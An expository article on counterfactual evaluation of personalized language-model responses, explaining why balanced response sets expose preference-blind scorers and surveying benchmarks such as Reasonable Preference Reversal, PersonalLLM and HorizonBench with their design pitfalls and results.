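# Counterfactual evaluation of personalized responses: testing whether a model tracks different user preferences on the same prompt

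## What the test asks, and why one preference per prompt is not enough

In work on large language models, personalization means fitting a response to the person who asked for it. One way to test for it is a counterfactual evaluation, in which the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed, changes what the user wants, and checks whether the model's responses, or the scores it gives to responses, change to match. The test is called counterfactual because it compares what the model does for one user with what it would have done for a user who wanted something else. Research on recommender systems and other web services uses the term for a different task, estimating from logs of past interactions how an untried system would have performed, as in *Robust Counterfactual Inferences using Feature Learning and their Applications* (2018).

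Suppose two people type "What is atrial fibrillation?" One wants two sentences saying that it is an irregular and often fast heartbeat that starts in the upper chambers of the heart, and that it raises the risk of a stroke. The other wants the mechanism: disordered electrical signals make the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, blood moves through them sluggishly and can clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes the stroke. Both answers are accurate, so an editor who did not know which person was asking would have no way to choose between them.

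In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. They argue that many judgments that one response is better than another, perhaps most, are non-basic, because some further fact about the user could reverse them. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They attribute the poor agreement between human annotators to the same ambiguity. In earlier studies, annotators gave the same verdict on a pair of responses only about 65 percent of the time.

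### Users, generators and reward models

A user preference is what a particular user wants from a response, such as brevity, a causal explanation or a certain topic. The user may have stated it or only implied it through past behaviour. The model sees it indirectly, through a user profile, which can be a description ("no medical training, likes short answers"), a set of past messages, or both. Where no description exists, researchers often supply a feedback history, a record of the user's earlier choices between responses. For the person who wants two sentences, the history might hold three old prompts, each with a short answer she chose and a long one she rejected. Nothing in it mentions brevity, so the model has to infer that preference. Many tests use synthetic users, whose preferences come from the experimenter or another model.

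The generator is the model that writes the response. Without information about the user, it writes a generic response. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a finished response $y$ and returns a number, $r(x,y)$, which developers use to train a generator or to choose among its responses. *FleetPilot* (2026) gives best-of-N selection as an example of the second use. The generator writes N responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares responses in place of a person. If its instructions include information about the user, it can serve as a personalized reward model without separate training.

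Developers usually fit a reward model to pairs of responses that people have compared. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, give the standard loss for a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability that the user chooses $y^+$. A personalized reward model also takes information about the user, $z$, as input, so $r(x,y \mid z)$ can differ between users for the same response.

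Without $z$, the model must fit one score difference to all users, even when they disagree. Suppose a share $q$ of them choose the long answer about atrial fibrillation, and let $d$ be the long answer's score minus the short answer's. The average loss is $-q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest at $d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If the users split evenly, $d$ is zero and the two answers score the same. If four in five want the long answer, $d$ is about 1.4, and the long answer scores higher for everyone, including the users who want the short one. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same contrast between detailed and concise answers to explain why a single reward function fails when users' preferences differ.

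### The counterfactual response set

The experimenter builds the test from a prompt $x$, user preferences $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and labels each $y_i$ as the best response under $p_i$. These $K$ responses form a counterfactual response set. In the example, $K$ is 2, and the user wants two sentences under $p_1$ and the mechanism under $p_2$.

The scorer under test, which may be a reward model or an LLM judge, assigns a number $s(x, y, p)$ to each response under each preference. A matched comparison tests whether the response $y_i$ scores higher than another response $y_j$ under $p_i$. Each prompt yields $K(K-1)$ matched comparisons. A comparison between two responses that are both wrong for the user, such as $y_2$ and $y_3$ under $p_1$, has no label and is not counted. Pairwise accuracy is the share of matched comparisons in which the response labelled as preferred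 scores higher. Set accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of prompts on which the scorer is right under every preference tested.

A preference-blind scorer gives each response the same score whatever the user prefers, so $s(x,y,p)$ is simply $s(x,y)$. The test compares each pair of responses, $y_i$ and $y_j$, once under $p_i$, where $y_i$ should score higher, and once under $p_j$, where $y_j$ should. Because the scores don't change, the scorer gets exactly one of the two comparisons right. Across all pairs, it gets $K(K-1)/2$ out of $K(K-1)$ comparisons right, which is exactly half. If the task is to pick the best of the $K$ responses, the scorer picks the same one every time, so it is right under one preference in $K$ and its set accuracy is zero.

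This argument doesn't depend on how well the scorer judges general quality. A model that is excellent at judging accuracy and clarity, but considers only those, gets half of the matched comparisons right, the same as a program that ranks responses alphabetically.

The argument requires balanced labels and no ties. If the experimenter tests $p_1$ four times as often as $p_2$, a blind scorer that favours $y_1$ reaches 80 percent accuracy. If the scorer gives two responses the same score and the experimenter counts ties as errors, its accuracy drops below half. Breaking ties with a coin toss restores it to half on average. Some tests use only one of the two orders for each prompt, chosen at random. A blind scorer's accuracy is then half on average rather than exactly half, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 prompts.

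A scorer that gets half the comparisons right may still respond to the preference, though. With two preferences, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the margins by which $y_1$ outscores $y_2$ under $p_1$ and under $p_2$. The scorer is right both times if $m_1$ is positive and $m_2$ is negative. Let $g = (m_1+m_2)/2$ be its general leaning towards $y_1$, and $h = (m_1-m_2)/2$ be how far each preference moves the margin from $g$. The scorer gets both comparisons right only when $h > |g|$. A reward model that responds to the user in the correct direction, but by less than its bias towards long answers, therefore gets the same score of half as a model that ignores the user, and only the margins distinguish the two.

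The test's design removes general quality from the measurement, so general quality needs a separate test. A program that only counted words, and had a record of which user wanted a short answer, would get full marks on the atrial fibrillation example, even if both answers were false.

### What general taste can win by itself

A one-sided pair has a preferred and a rejected response for one user, with no second user for whom the order reverses. Suppose the experimenter keeps only the person who wants two sentences, and pairs her short answer with a long one that goes off topic and contains a factual error. The item includes a profile, so it looks like a test of personalization, but a scorer without access to the profile will still pick the short answer.

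Each example in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has a query, one user profile, a chosen response that follows the user's criteria and a rejected response that violates them. Such a pair can still be hard for a scorer that can't see the profile if the two responses are equally good in general. The format doesn't guarantee that they are, but scoring the same pairs without the profile is a way to check.

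Pitis and colleagues ran this check on two datasets with nine models, including dedicated reward models and GPT-4 Turbo. On Preference Bench, an existing dataset that states a context for each comparison, the models agreed with the labels 80 to 95 percent of the time without seeing the context. Adding the context raised agreement by at most about two points and slightly lowered it for one model. On the criteria part of their own Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset, where every context has a counterpart that reverses the label, the same models scored between 49 and 52 percent without context. A developer who used only Preference Bench could therefore have mistaken a model with no sensitivity to the user for a nearly perfect one.

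Partial disagreement between users produces a milder form of the same illusion. Poddar and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, which sees no user information, with their own method, which infers a user's preferences from a few earlier choices. In their first dataset, Pets, two synthetic users rank four kinds of animal. The second uses UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses scored separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and each synthetic user cares about one of those qualities. The figures below are pairwise accuracies for models built on GPT-2.

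| Dataset | Where the users differ | No user information | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (Full) | Two users agree on the best and worst animal and disagree on the middle two | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets (Divergent) | The same users, only the comparisons on which they disagree | 63.3% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | Two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, without the pairs on which they agree | 49.8% | 74.8% |
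| UF-P-4 | Four users with one quality each, without the pairs on which all agree | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Four animals make six possible pairings, and the two users in Pets conflict on only one of them. The ordinary model can therefore score 94.9 percent without adapting to either user on that pairing. In Pets (Divergent), the users conflict on every comparison, so the model's 63.3 percent needs another explanation. Poddar and colleagues attribute such above-chance results to imbalance, in which one group supplies more of the labels and the model fits the majority. On UF-P-2, which comes closest to a balanced set of opposite preferences, the ordinary model is right half the time.

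With four users, a pair of responses can also split them three to one, and a blind scorer that sides with the majority is right for three of the four users. Wang and colleagues, using newer but still small models, found that a reward model without user information was about 58 percent accurate on UF-P-4 and just under 50 percent accurate on UF-P-2. When they added the feedback history to the prompt of their smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, it reached 60.5 percent on UF-P-4 and 53.3 percent on UF-P-2. Although accuracy was higher on UF-P-4, the gain over the blind baseline was smaller there, at 2.1 points compared with about 3.5 on UF-P-2.

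The choice of user can matter even more than the choice of dataset. In another experiment, Pitis and colleagues wrote five synthetic user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo label the same test pairs from the standpoint of each, and then scored the pairs with a reward model that was given no profile. The model agreed with 78 percent of the labels for one profile and 31 percent for another, with an average of 53 percent across all five. Someone who tested only the profile with 78 percent agreement would have concluded that the model personalizes well, when its default preferences just happened to resemble that user's.

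### Inferring a preference, recognising a fit and writing a response

When blind scorers can do no better than chance, a test can show whether a model responds to the user at all. It can't show why a model failed, because it may require three abilities at once: inferring the preference from evidence, recognising which response fits it, and writing a response that fits. Stating the preference outright ("the user wants two sentences") removes the need to infer it, and supplying finished responses removes the need to write one.

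Pitis and colleagues put the division between inference and recognition into an inequality. Let $\Delta_p$ be the true difference in value between two responses for a user with preference $p$. Let $\hat\Delta_p$ be the model's estimate of that difference when it knows $p$, and $\hat\Delta_{\hat p}$ its estimate when it relies on an inferred preference $\hat p$. Then

$$|\Delta_p - \hat\Delta_{\hat p}| \;\le\; |\Delta_p - \hat\Delta_p| \;+\; |\hat\Delta_p - \hat\Delta_{\hat p}|$$

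The first term on the right is the error that remains even with the true preference in hand, a failure of recognition. The second is the error that a wrong guess about the user adds. (Their own version speaks of "context", which covers more than user preferences.)

The five profiles show how an experimenter can estimate errors in inferring a profile separately from errors in applying it. Given the true profile, the fine-tuned reward model agreed with 80 percent of the labels on average. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from the user's earlier choices, agreement was 64 percent with two choices, 70 percent with eight and 76 percent with 32. With 32 choices, then, imperfect inference lowered agreement by about four points, and the other 20 points of disagreement remained even with the true profile. Some of that disagreement may come from errors in the labels, which came from a model rather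 than users.

A model can also use a feedback history without inferring the user's preference from it. Wang and colleagues tested reward models that receive the history in the prompt by swapping its "chosen" and "rejected" labels while keeping the responses the same. The altered history describes a user with the opposite preferences, so a model that had inferred the preference should reverse its predictions. On average, only 14 percent of the initially correct predictions changed. The models were certainly using the history, because one of them reached 97 percent accuracy on the UF-P-2 training data with it and 48 percent without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as cues in the user's earlier questions. Both models are very small by current standards, with about half a billion and one billion parameters, so the 14 percent is no estimate for a frontier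 model. It is still worth checking models of any size for this problem.

A reward model has to rank the responses in the set, but a generator can write one outside it, such as a two-sentence summary followed by the mechanism. That compromise may please both users moderately without any knowledge of either, so the counting argument does not carry over directly. General polish can also raise a response's personalization score without any knowledge of the user. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. An LLM judge of personalization rated the result 1.78, against 0.81 for a generic response. Both are low on a scale that runs to 10, but the pretence alone more than doubled the score.

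Spohn and colleagues' remedy is to apply balanced preferences to generated text. Each synthetic user has traits that show in their writing, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden random table $C$ converts those traits into preferences about responses, such as a liking for persuasive prose. The reward for a response is the sum of $C_{ji}\,a_i\,J_j$ over user traits $i$ and response qualities $j$, where $a_i$ records the user's trait and $J_j$ is the judge's score for the quality. They draw $C$ independently of the user, the prompt and the generic response, with positive and negative signs equally likely. Each term for a generic response therefore has expected value $\mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\cdot\mathbb{E}[a_i J_j]$, which is zero because the first factor is zero, so any bias the judge has towards long or formal prose cancels. It cancels only on average over many random tables, whereas the half in a balanced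 response set holds for each prompt. Spohn and colleagues average their results over ten tables.

The same benchmark also tests how well a system infers a preference separately from how well it writes to that preference. In one system, a classifier reads the user's past prompts, predicts her strongest style preference and passes it to the generator as an instruction. Spohn and colleagues add a version that bypasses the classifier and gives the generator the true preference. If that version does well and the full system does badly, the problem is the inference. If both do badly, either the generator cannot follow the instruction or a single style instruction is too crude to help.

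A model's ability to recognize which response a user prefers can also differ from its ability to write one. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the two abilities as separate tasks in *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports that methods whose reward-model accuracy differed by 20 points generated responses of almost identical quality.

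## Building the preferences and the responses

To build a counterfactual response set, the experimenter has to decide which preferences to test, how the model will learn of them, and how to obtain the best response for each. The experimenter must first choose a prompt with several good answers, where the best one depends on the user. "My bread always comes out dense" is such a prompt. "At what temperature does ethanol boil?" has one right answer, so users can differ only in how much additional detail they want.

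### One set from start to finish

Suppose user 1 wants instructions and no theory, while user 2 wants to know the cause and will work out the remedy herself. The experimenter writes one response for each:

- $y_1$: "Leave the dough until it has grown by half, then shape it gently and bake it in a covered pot."
- $y_2$: "Yeast works slowly in a cool kitchen, so the dough still has too little gas when you bake it."

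Each is a single plausible sentence, and their lengths differ by one word, so general quality gives a scorer little reason to favour either.

If the test concerns recognition alone, the user profile can state the preference ("wants instructions, not reasons"), and the set is complete. To test inference as well, the experimenter replaces that statement with a feedback history:

| Earlier question | Instruction | Explanation |
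|---|---|---|
| "My bicycle chain keeps slipping." | "Measure the chain with a wear gauge and replace it if it has stretched." | "A worn chain has stretched, so its links ride up over the teeth." |
| "The windows are wet every morning." | "Wipe the glass dry and open a window for about ten minutes after breakfast." | "Air cools against the glass overnight and can no longer hold all its moisture." |
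| "My phone dies by noon." | "Dim the screen, close the map app and charge the phone at lunch." | "An old battery stores less charge, and the screen uses most of it." |

User 1 chose the instruction all three times, and user 2 chose the explanation. Both saw the same questions and the same responses, so the two histories differ only in the choices. A model therefore can't tell the users apart by their earlier questions, which is the shortcut that Wang and colleagues suspected in their small reward models. The labels follow directly:

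| User | Preference | Should score higher | Should score lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, no theory | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
| 2 | The cause, no instructions | $y_2$ | $y_1$ |

A preference-blind scorer gets one of these two rows right, but a scorer can get both right without inferring anything about either user. Suppose the experimenter adds a fourth question to the history, "Why does my pizza dough tear?" The instruction is "Leave the dough in a covered bowl for an hour before you shape it", and the explanation is "The dough has had too little time in a warm kitchen and is still stiff." The instruction shares "leave", "covered" and "shape" with $y_1$, and the explanation shares "too little", "kitchen" and "still" with $y_2$. A program that counts the words each candidate shares with the user's chosen responses now reaches full pairwise and set accuracy.

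Balanced labels don't catch this program because it isn't preference-blind: it reads the history, but only to count shared words. The simplest fix is to use histories about subjects other than the prompt's, as the first three questions do. A stricter fix is to make the word overlap favor the wrong response, by rewriting the pizza item so that the instruction uses words from $y_2$ and the explanation uses words from $y_1$. The word counter should then get both users wrong, while a scorer that infers each user's preference should still get both right.

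Some overlap is legitimate evidence, though. The word "so" appears in both the explanation about the bicycle chain and $y_2$ because both sentences give a cause, which is what user 2 likes.

### Which preferences to test

The two bread users want opposite things. Opposite preferences are the easiest to label, and sometimes the experimenter can derive the ideal response. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this with length in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. Their method, P-DPO, trains a generator directly on users' choices between responses and learns a separate set of numbers to represent each user. They took a public collection of Reddit posts, each with two summaries and the identity of the worker who had compared them, and kept the ten workers with the most comparisons. They then replaced the workers' own preferences with a rule under which seven workers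 always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one.

A worker $u$ who always picks the shorter summary does so with probability 1. Under the standard model of choice, that means

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{short}}, u) - r(x, y_{\text{long}}, u)\big) = 1$$

The function $\sigma$ approaches 1 only as the difference in reward grows without limit. The reward for any summary is therefore lower than the reward for any shorter one by an unlimited margin, and the best summary for this worker has no words.

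As the derivation predicts, the trained generator wrote nothing for the three workers who preferred short summaries and much longer summaries for the other seven when tested on 50 prompts. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model had extended the rule beyond its examples. Li, Zhou and colleagues also predicted that, for an unknown user, the model would behave like one trained without user information, which favours long summaries because most workers do. The summary lengths matched this prediction.

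A big advantage of this design is that a word count is enough to check the responses, without an LLM judge or doubtful labels. But the ideal response for workers who prefer short summaries is an empty one, which is useless to a real reader. The derivation also gives a definite answer only for these workers. There is no longest possible summary, so for the seven who prefer long ones, the experimenter can only check whether the model's summaries get longer.

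Using opposite preferences can also produce synthetic users whom few real people resemble. In a second experiment, Li, Zhou and colleagues used an existing dataset with six synthetic users, made from three pairs of opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. One of the six prefers unfriendly responses because the design required an opposite to the user who prefers friendly ones, whether or not many people share that preference.

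Pitis and colleagues avoided directly opposed criteria when they built the Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset. They started with about 42,000 prompts that had no explicitly correct answer. For each prompt, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a handful of categories from a list of 40, such as humour, scientific rigour and economic feasibility, and asked it to write two specific criteria and two responses. They told it to choose unrelated criteria and to avoid superficial ones, such as the level of detail. Both responses had to be good, each had to be clearly better under its own criterion, and each criterion had to be one that a fair number of people would likely hold.

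GPT-4 Turbo then checked every proposal against these requirements, with instructions to reject doubtful ones. About 32,000 pairs passed. A second round of writing and checking added a short scenario for each criterion and left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts shared between the two sets. Each pair yields two labelled comparisons, one for each criterion, for a total of more than 20,000.

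One of the prompts asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under the first criterion, the better response uses nutritional facts and history. Under the second, it considers the economic impact on the food industry. It is easier to imagine a real user with either of these preferences than one who wants an unfriendly response. But the two preferences are compatible, unlike preferences for short and long responses. An essay that covered nutrition, history and economics might satisfy both users better than either response in the dataset. In a test of generators, such an essay would be another compromise that a model could write without knowing anything about either user.

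Tastes that are hard to put into words need another approach. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, made synthetic users out of ten open-source reward models. User $i$ scores a response by a weighted sum of the ten models' scores:

$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w^i_b \, RM_b(x,y)$$

Here $RM_b$ is one of the reward models and $w^i_b$ is the weight that user $i$ gives it. The weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard source of random shares that add up to one. Its parameter $\alpha$ sets how varied the users are. When $\alpha$ is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so a thousand users amount to only ten types. When $\alpha$ is large, the weights are nearly equal, so everyone likes the same responses. Zollo and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.05$ for most of their work.

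They compared 1,000 such users with the more common method of persona prompting, in which a model judges responses on behalf of a described person, such as someone of a certain age and profession. Each prompt had eight candidate responses. A majority of the weighted users shared the same favourite on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90 percent for the personas. On roughly 60 percent of prompts, at least five of the eight responses were some weighted user's favourite, compared with about 30 percent for the personas. The comparison may be unfair to persona prompting, because it used a general reward model to judge for the personas, and such models often give too little weight to added context.

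Unlike a fixed set of labels, the weighted users can score any response, including one that a generator has just written, so the experimenter needs no new labels. But people can't interpret these users' preferences, so the experimenter can't state them in a profile to test recognition alone, and a human annotator can't check whether a label is right.

The weights also don't guarantee balanced disagreement. If one response is the favourite of more than half the users on half the prompts, a scorer that ignores the user's preferences and always picks the most popular response is right more than a quarter of the time, compared with one in eight for a random pick. To get an exact chance level, the experimenter has to select pairs of users who disagree about the same two responses and test both users.

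### How the model learns of the preference

Evidence of a user's preferences ranges from a stated criterion, which is the most direct, to a long conversation, which is the least. Pitis and colleagues tested several forms in between. In the scenario version of their dataset, a description of up to 100 words explains why the user is asking and implies the criterion without naming it. For the pineapple essay, one scenario describes a student preparing for a business competition. The five user profiles described earlier are more general because each covers a user's choices across many prompts. The percentages below show how often each model agreed with the dataset's label.

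| Scorer | Stated criterion | Scenario | General profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base model | 72.6 | 66.9 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned to follow instructions | 92.5 | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 73.8 |
| Mistral reward model (7 billion parameters) | 86.7 | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| The same reward model, fine-tuned on this dataset | 98.5 | 96.2 | 80.3 |
| The dataset's makers, 100 items per column | 97 | 95 | not tested |

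Every model did worse as the evidence became less direct. The last column is not strictly comparable with the others, because its labels come from GPT-4 Turbo's reading of each profile. GPT-4 Turbo's results may be somewhat low, because it rated each response separately in whole numbers and often gave both the same score, and Pitis and colleagues broke these ties at random.

These results come from 2024 models, on a dataset that its makers call "easy" once the scorer has read the context. They accepted that to get labels that people would agree with. To check the labels, they judged 200 items themselves without seeing them, and agreed with 97 percent of the labels on criteria and 95 percent on scenarios. Outside annotators might have agreed less often, since the makers knew what kind of difference to look for.

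The fine-tuned reward model agreed with the labels slightly more often than people did. It had trained on pairs from the same source, so it may have learned patterns specific to GPT-4 Turbo as well as how to apply a criterion. But some of the skill transferred to other data. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 68 to 79 percent on Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset that pairs responses written for different system prompts.

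In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two responses better suited a synthetic user. In one condition, they gave the models a profile of the user's demographic details, personality and preferences, so the models did not have to infer it. In a second, the models received no profile but could use records retrieved from the user's past activity. In a third, they received no information about the user. Models performed best with the profile throughout, while in most cases they did about as well with retrieved records as with no information.

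In one example, a user from northeast China asks what to eat to recover after skiing. The retrieved records are about a fat-loss diet and don't mention where the user lives, so a model that relies on them can't account for the cold or the regional food. A low score with retrieved records may therefore reflect poor retrieval as much as poor reasoning about the user.

A feedback history requires no description of the user, but it can improve responses for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences. Zollo and colleagues built a history for each of 1,000 synthetic users from five earlier prompts similar to the test prompt, with the user's most and least preferred of the eight responses to each. They then gave up to five of these examples to a small generator, Llama 3 8B. Its responses improved most when the examples contained only preferred responses, but they also improved when the examples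 contained only rejected responses falsely labeled as preferred.

Zollo and colleagues point out that stronger models wrote all the example responses, so even the rejected ones were useful demonstrations of good writing. Comparing a generator with and without a user's history therefore overstates how much it has learned about that user. A fairer baseline is another user's history with equally good responses.

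The least direct evidence is a long record of ordinary conversation, in which preferences come up in passing and may later change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of simulated conversation for each of 360 synthetic users, with an average of about 4,300 turns or 163,000 tokens per user. Software first sets the user's preferences at each point, and a language model then writes conversations that fit them. Occasionally a life event changes several preferences at once. A later conversation mentions the event but not the new preferences, so the model being tested has to infer them.

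One synthetic user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she responds warmly to support offered through stories. Later events include a fire at the restaurant and a national award, and by November her recorded preference is step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The model must choose among five replies: a story, a three-step plan, a series of questions, several quick tips and a few lines of pure sympathy. The plan is correct, and choosing the story would suggest that the model still relies on what she liked in September.

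Li, Paranjape and colleagues gave 4,245 questions of this kind to 25 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent correctly, and the average was 26.3 percent. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from random guessing, which is possible because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models got wrong without the history. On average, the models answered 27.9 percent correctly when the preference had not changed and 2.7 points less when it had, so outdated beliefs about the user explain only a small part of the difficulty. When the old preference was among the options, the models chose it in 29.2 percent of their errors, only slightly more than the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly.

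A smaller experiment on 200 questions separates the effect of the record's length from the difficulty of inferring the preference. It used two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the second row of the table, the models received only the relevant conversations, about 5,300 tokens for a typical question. In the third row, they received the same conversations plus a sentence in which the user states the new preference.

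| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Cutting the history to a small fraction of its length did not help either model, but adding one sentence plainly stating the preference helped both. An unrelated sentence in the same place made no difference to GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by about five points, so part of Gemini's smaller gain may have nothing to do with the preference. For GPT-6 Astra, at least, the main difficulty was inferring the preference from the event.

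Even with the change stated, GPT-6 Astra missed half the questions. Some of the remaining errors may come from the answer options. When the two models read one option at a time, without any history, and named the preference it expressed, they matched the benchmark's record about 82 percent of the time. The event may also not lead to the intended preference, since a person who wins an award won't necessarily start wanting plans. Three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the event, and a majority picked the intended new preference on 87 percent of 60 questions. Uncertain labels can't account for most of the failures, however, because the original 25 models were right only 29.9 percent of the time on the 42 questions where all three annotators picked the intended preference.

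### Where the responses come from

The bread example uses a separate response written for each preference. This guarantees that every response is best for someone, but the writer, whether a person or a model, tends to repeat the wording of the preference. In the pineapple example, the second criterion mentions "economic impact", and the response written for it begins with an "economic perspective" and goes on to "economic benefits". The other response contains "nutritional" and "historical", as does its own criterion. A program that matched words could label this pair correctly. Checking that people agree with the labels doesn't catch this problem, because people notice the same words. The two responses differ clearly on the criteria, but both fail the task, because the prompt asked for a five-paragraph essay and neither is one.

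Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo give each response an additional quality, unrelated to the two criteria, so that the pair would be less alike and look like the work of two different models. Such pairs are closer to those a reward model scores in practice, but a blind scorer may prefer one response for its added quality. Testing both criteria on the same pair cancels the effect of that preference on the accuracy score.

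Zollo and colleagues kept responses from repeating the wording of a profile by collecting them from models that were given no information about users. They drew 10,402 open-ended prompts from four existing datasets and had eight of the strongest models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each answer every prompt once. Using only strong models also keeps the responses close in general quality, whereas many older datasets pair a good response with a plainly bad one.

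The drawback is that the responses may not differ in ways that matter to the users. On about 40 percent of prompts, at most four of the eight responses were anyone's favourite. The experimenter has to score the responses first, drop the ones that nobody prefers, and keep only the prompts on which at least two users disagree.

Rewriting a single response gives closer control. *HorizonBench* starts each question with the reply that suits the user's current preference. A language model then proposes four values that contrast with that preference as sharply as possible and rewrites the reply to fit each one. If the preference has changed, the old value is one of the four. *HorizonBench* instructs the model to keep the same tone, helpfulness and general structure, so that the replies differ mainly in the attribute being tested.

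Rewriting can still introduce faults. While developing the benchmark, Li, Paranjape and colleagues asked annotators to choose the best reply for the user and found that some options paraphrased each other, some did not express the intended value, and some stated a value outright, as in "your spontaneity tolerance is at 0.6". They corrected these faults before release, but anyone who rewrites responses with a model should expect to see them.

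A *HorizonBench* question has the five responses of a counterfactual response set but only one of its five users. It doesn't test, for example, which reply would be right if the restaurant owner still preferred stories. A blind scorer's expected accuracy is therefore not guaranteed to be exactly one in five. The correct reply is the original and the other four are rewrites, so a scorer that can detect rewriting will tend to score above that if it favours originals and below it if it favours rewrites. To remove this bias, the experimenter would generate four more histories for each question, one for each of the other preference values, and ask the same question after each. The benchmark's software could in principle produce these histories, though each one is long.

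A fourth way to produce responses is to give the generator different amounts of information about the user. Tao and colleagues obtained three answers to each question: one from a generator given the person's main characteristics and relevant preferences, one from a generator with 80 percent of the profile hidden, and a generic response. Nine annotators picked the answer that best matched the profile and was most helpful, and the majority choice became the label. For the harder questions, four models rewrote the answers so that they differed less, and the annotators compared the rewritten answers in pairs.

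The benchmark has 8,298 such comparisons in three levels of difficulty. The easy ones pair the annotators' choice with a generic or badly matched answer. The medium and hard ones use the pairs of rewritten answers, sorted by how well the annotators agreed. On questions written for a particular user, GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 91 percent of the easy comparisons, 77 percent of the medium ones and 69 percent of the hard ones.

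The human annotators judged each pair for one person at a time, so the benchmark's pairs are one-sided, like those in *Personalized RewardBench*, rather than counterfactual. The annotators' instructions also combined fit to the profile with helpfulness, so an answer that is better for everyone can win on helpfulness. Tao and colleagues scored the answers with a general reward model and found that its verbosity score alone picked out the correct answer in a large share of the easy comparisons, probably because an answer written from a profile tends to say more than a generic one. In the hard comparisons, the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. A model that scores 69 percent there may be failing to understand the person, or its choices may differ from labels that several annotators would also have disputed.

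An experimenter could convert such a benchmark by showing annotators each pair again with a different person's profile and keeping only the pairs where the majority choice reverses. This would roughly double the annotation work and eliminate many pairs, since a generic answer rarely becomes the better one for someone else with a detailed profile.

### Known labels or realistic preferences

Labels are most reliable when the experimenter invents the preferences and makes them conflict sharply. Real preferences are usually weaker and less tidy. Most people whose bread is dense would like an instruction with a short reason, and would only slightly prefer one of the two responses above to the other.

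Weak preferences limit what a test can measure. Suppose that seven times out of ten, user 1 would choose the instruction and user 2 would choose the explanation. If the experimenter uses a single choice from each user as the label, even a scorer that always predicts each user's more likely choice will match any one label only 70 percent of the time. It will match both labels on a prompt 49 percent of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7$). When the users have opposed preferences and choose consistently, both limits are close to 100 percent, so a low score must come from the scorer's errors.

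In the study behind *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described an event they expected in the next two weeks, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale before and after the event. In 17.5 percent of cases, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Based on this figure, the researchers had events change a synthetic user's preferences 15 percent of the time. The share of events rises to about 70 percent if one-point movements count. Small shifts were therefore far more common than large ones, but the synthetic users' preferences shift only by large amounts. The participants were also not typical users, since nearly all were under 40 and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training.

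A profile can also combine preferences unrealistically. To make their general profiles, Pitis and colleagues took 20 items at random, chose the preferred response in each at random, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to describe a person who would have made those choices. They repeated this 20 times and kept five profiles that differed enough from one another. These profiles are varied, but a real person's tastes tend to be related in ways that random choices don't reproduce. A model that has learned those patterns from real people could be at a disadvantage here, because it would often be wrong when it made reasonable guesses about one preference from another.

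Described personas have the opposite problem, because they lead annotators to guess too much about the user. In the skiing example, the better answer is supposed to draw on the food of the user's home region. Someone from northeast China might not want that after a day of skiing, and an annotator reading the profile can only guess. The label then reflects what people expect such a user to like, so a model can match it by stereotyping.

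To estimate how closely their synthetic users resemble people, Zollo and colleagues asked the whole group survey questions and compared the spread of its answers with that of the American public. On a scale where 1 means identical, the group scored 0.839, higher than any of the language models in an earlier study. But two groups can give similar answers overall without containing similar individuals, and opinions on survey topics such as hiring software are different from preferences among chatbot responses. Zollo and colleagues defend their approach as a demanding setting for developing methods, and don't claim that the users are faithful copies of people.

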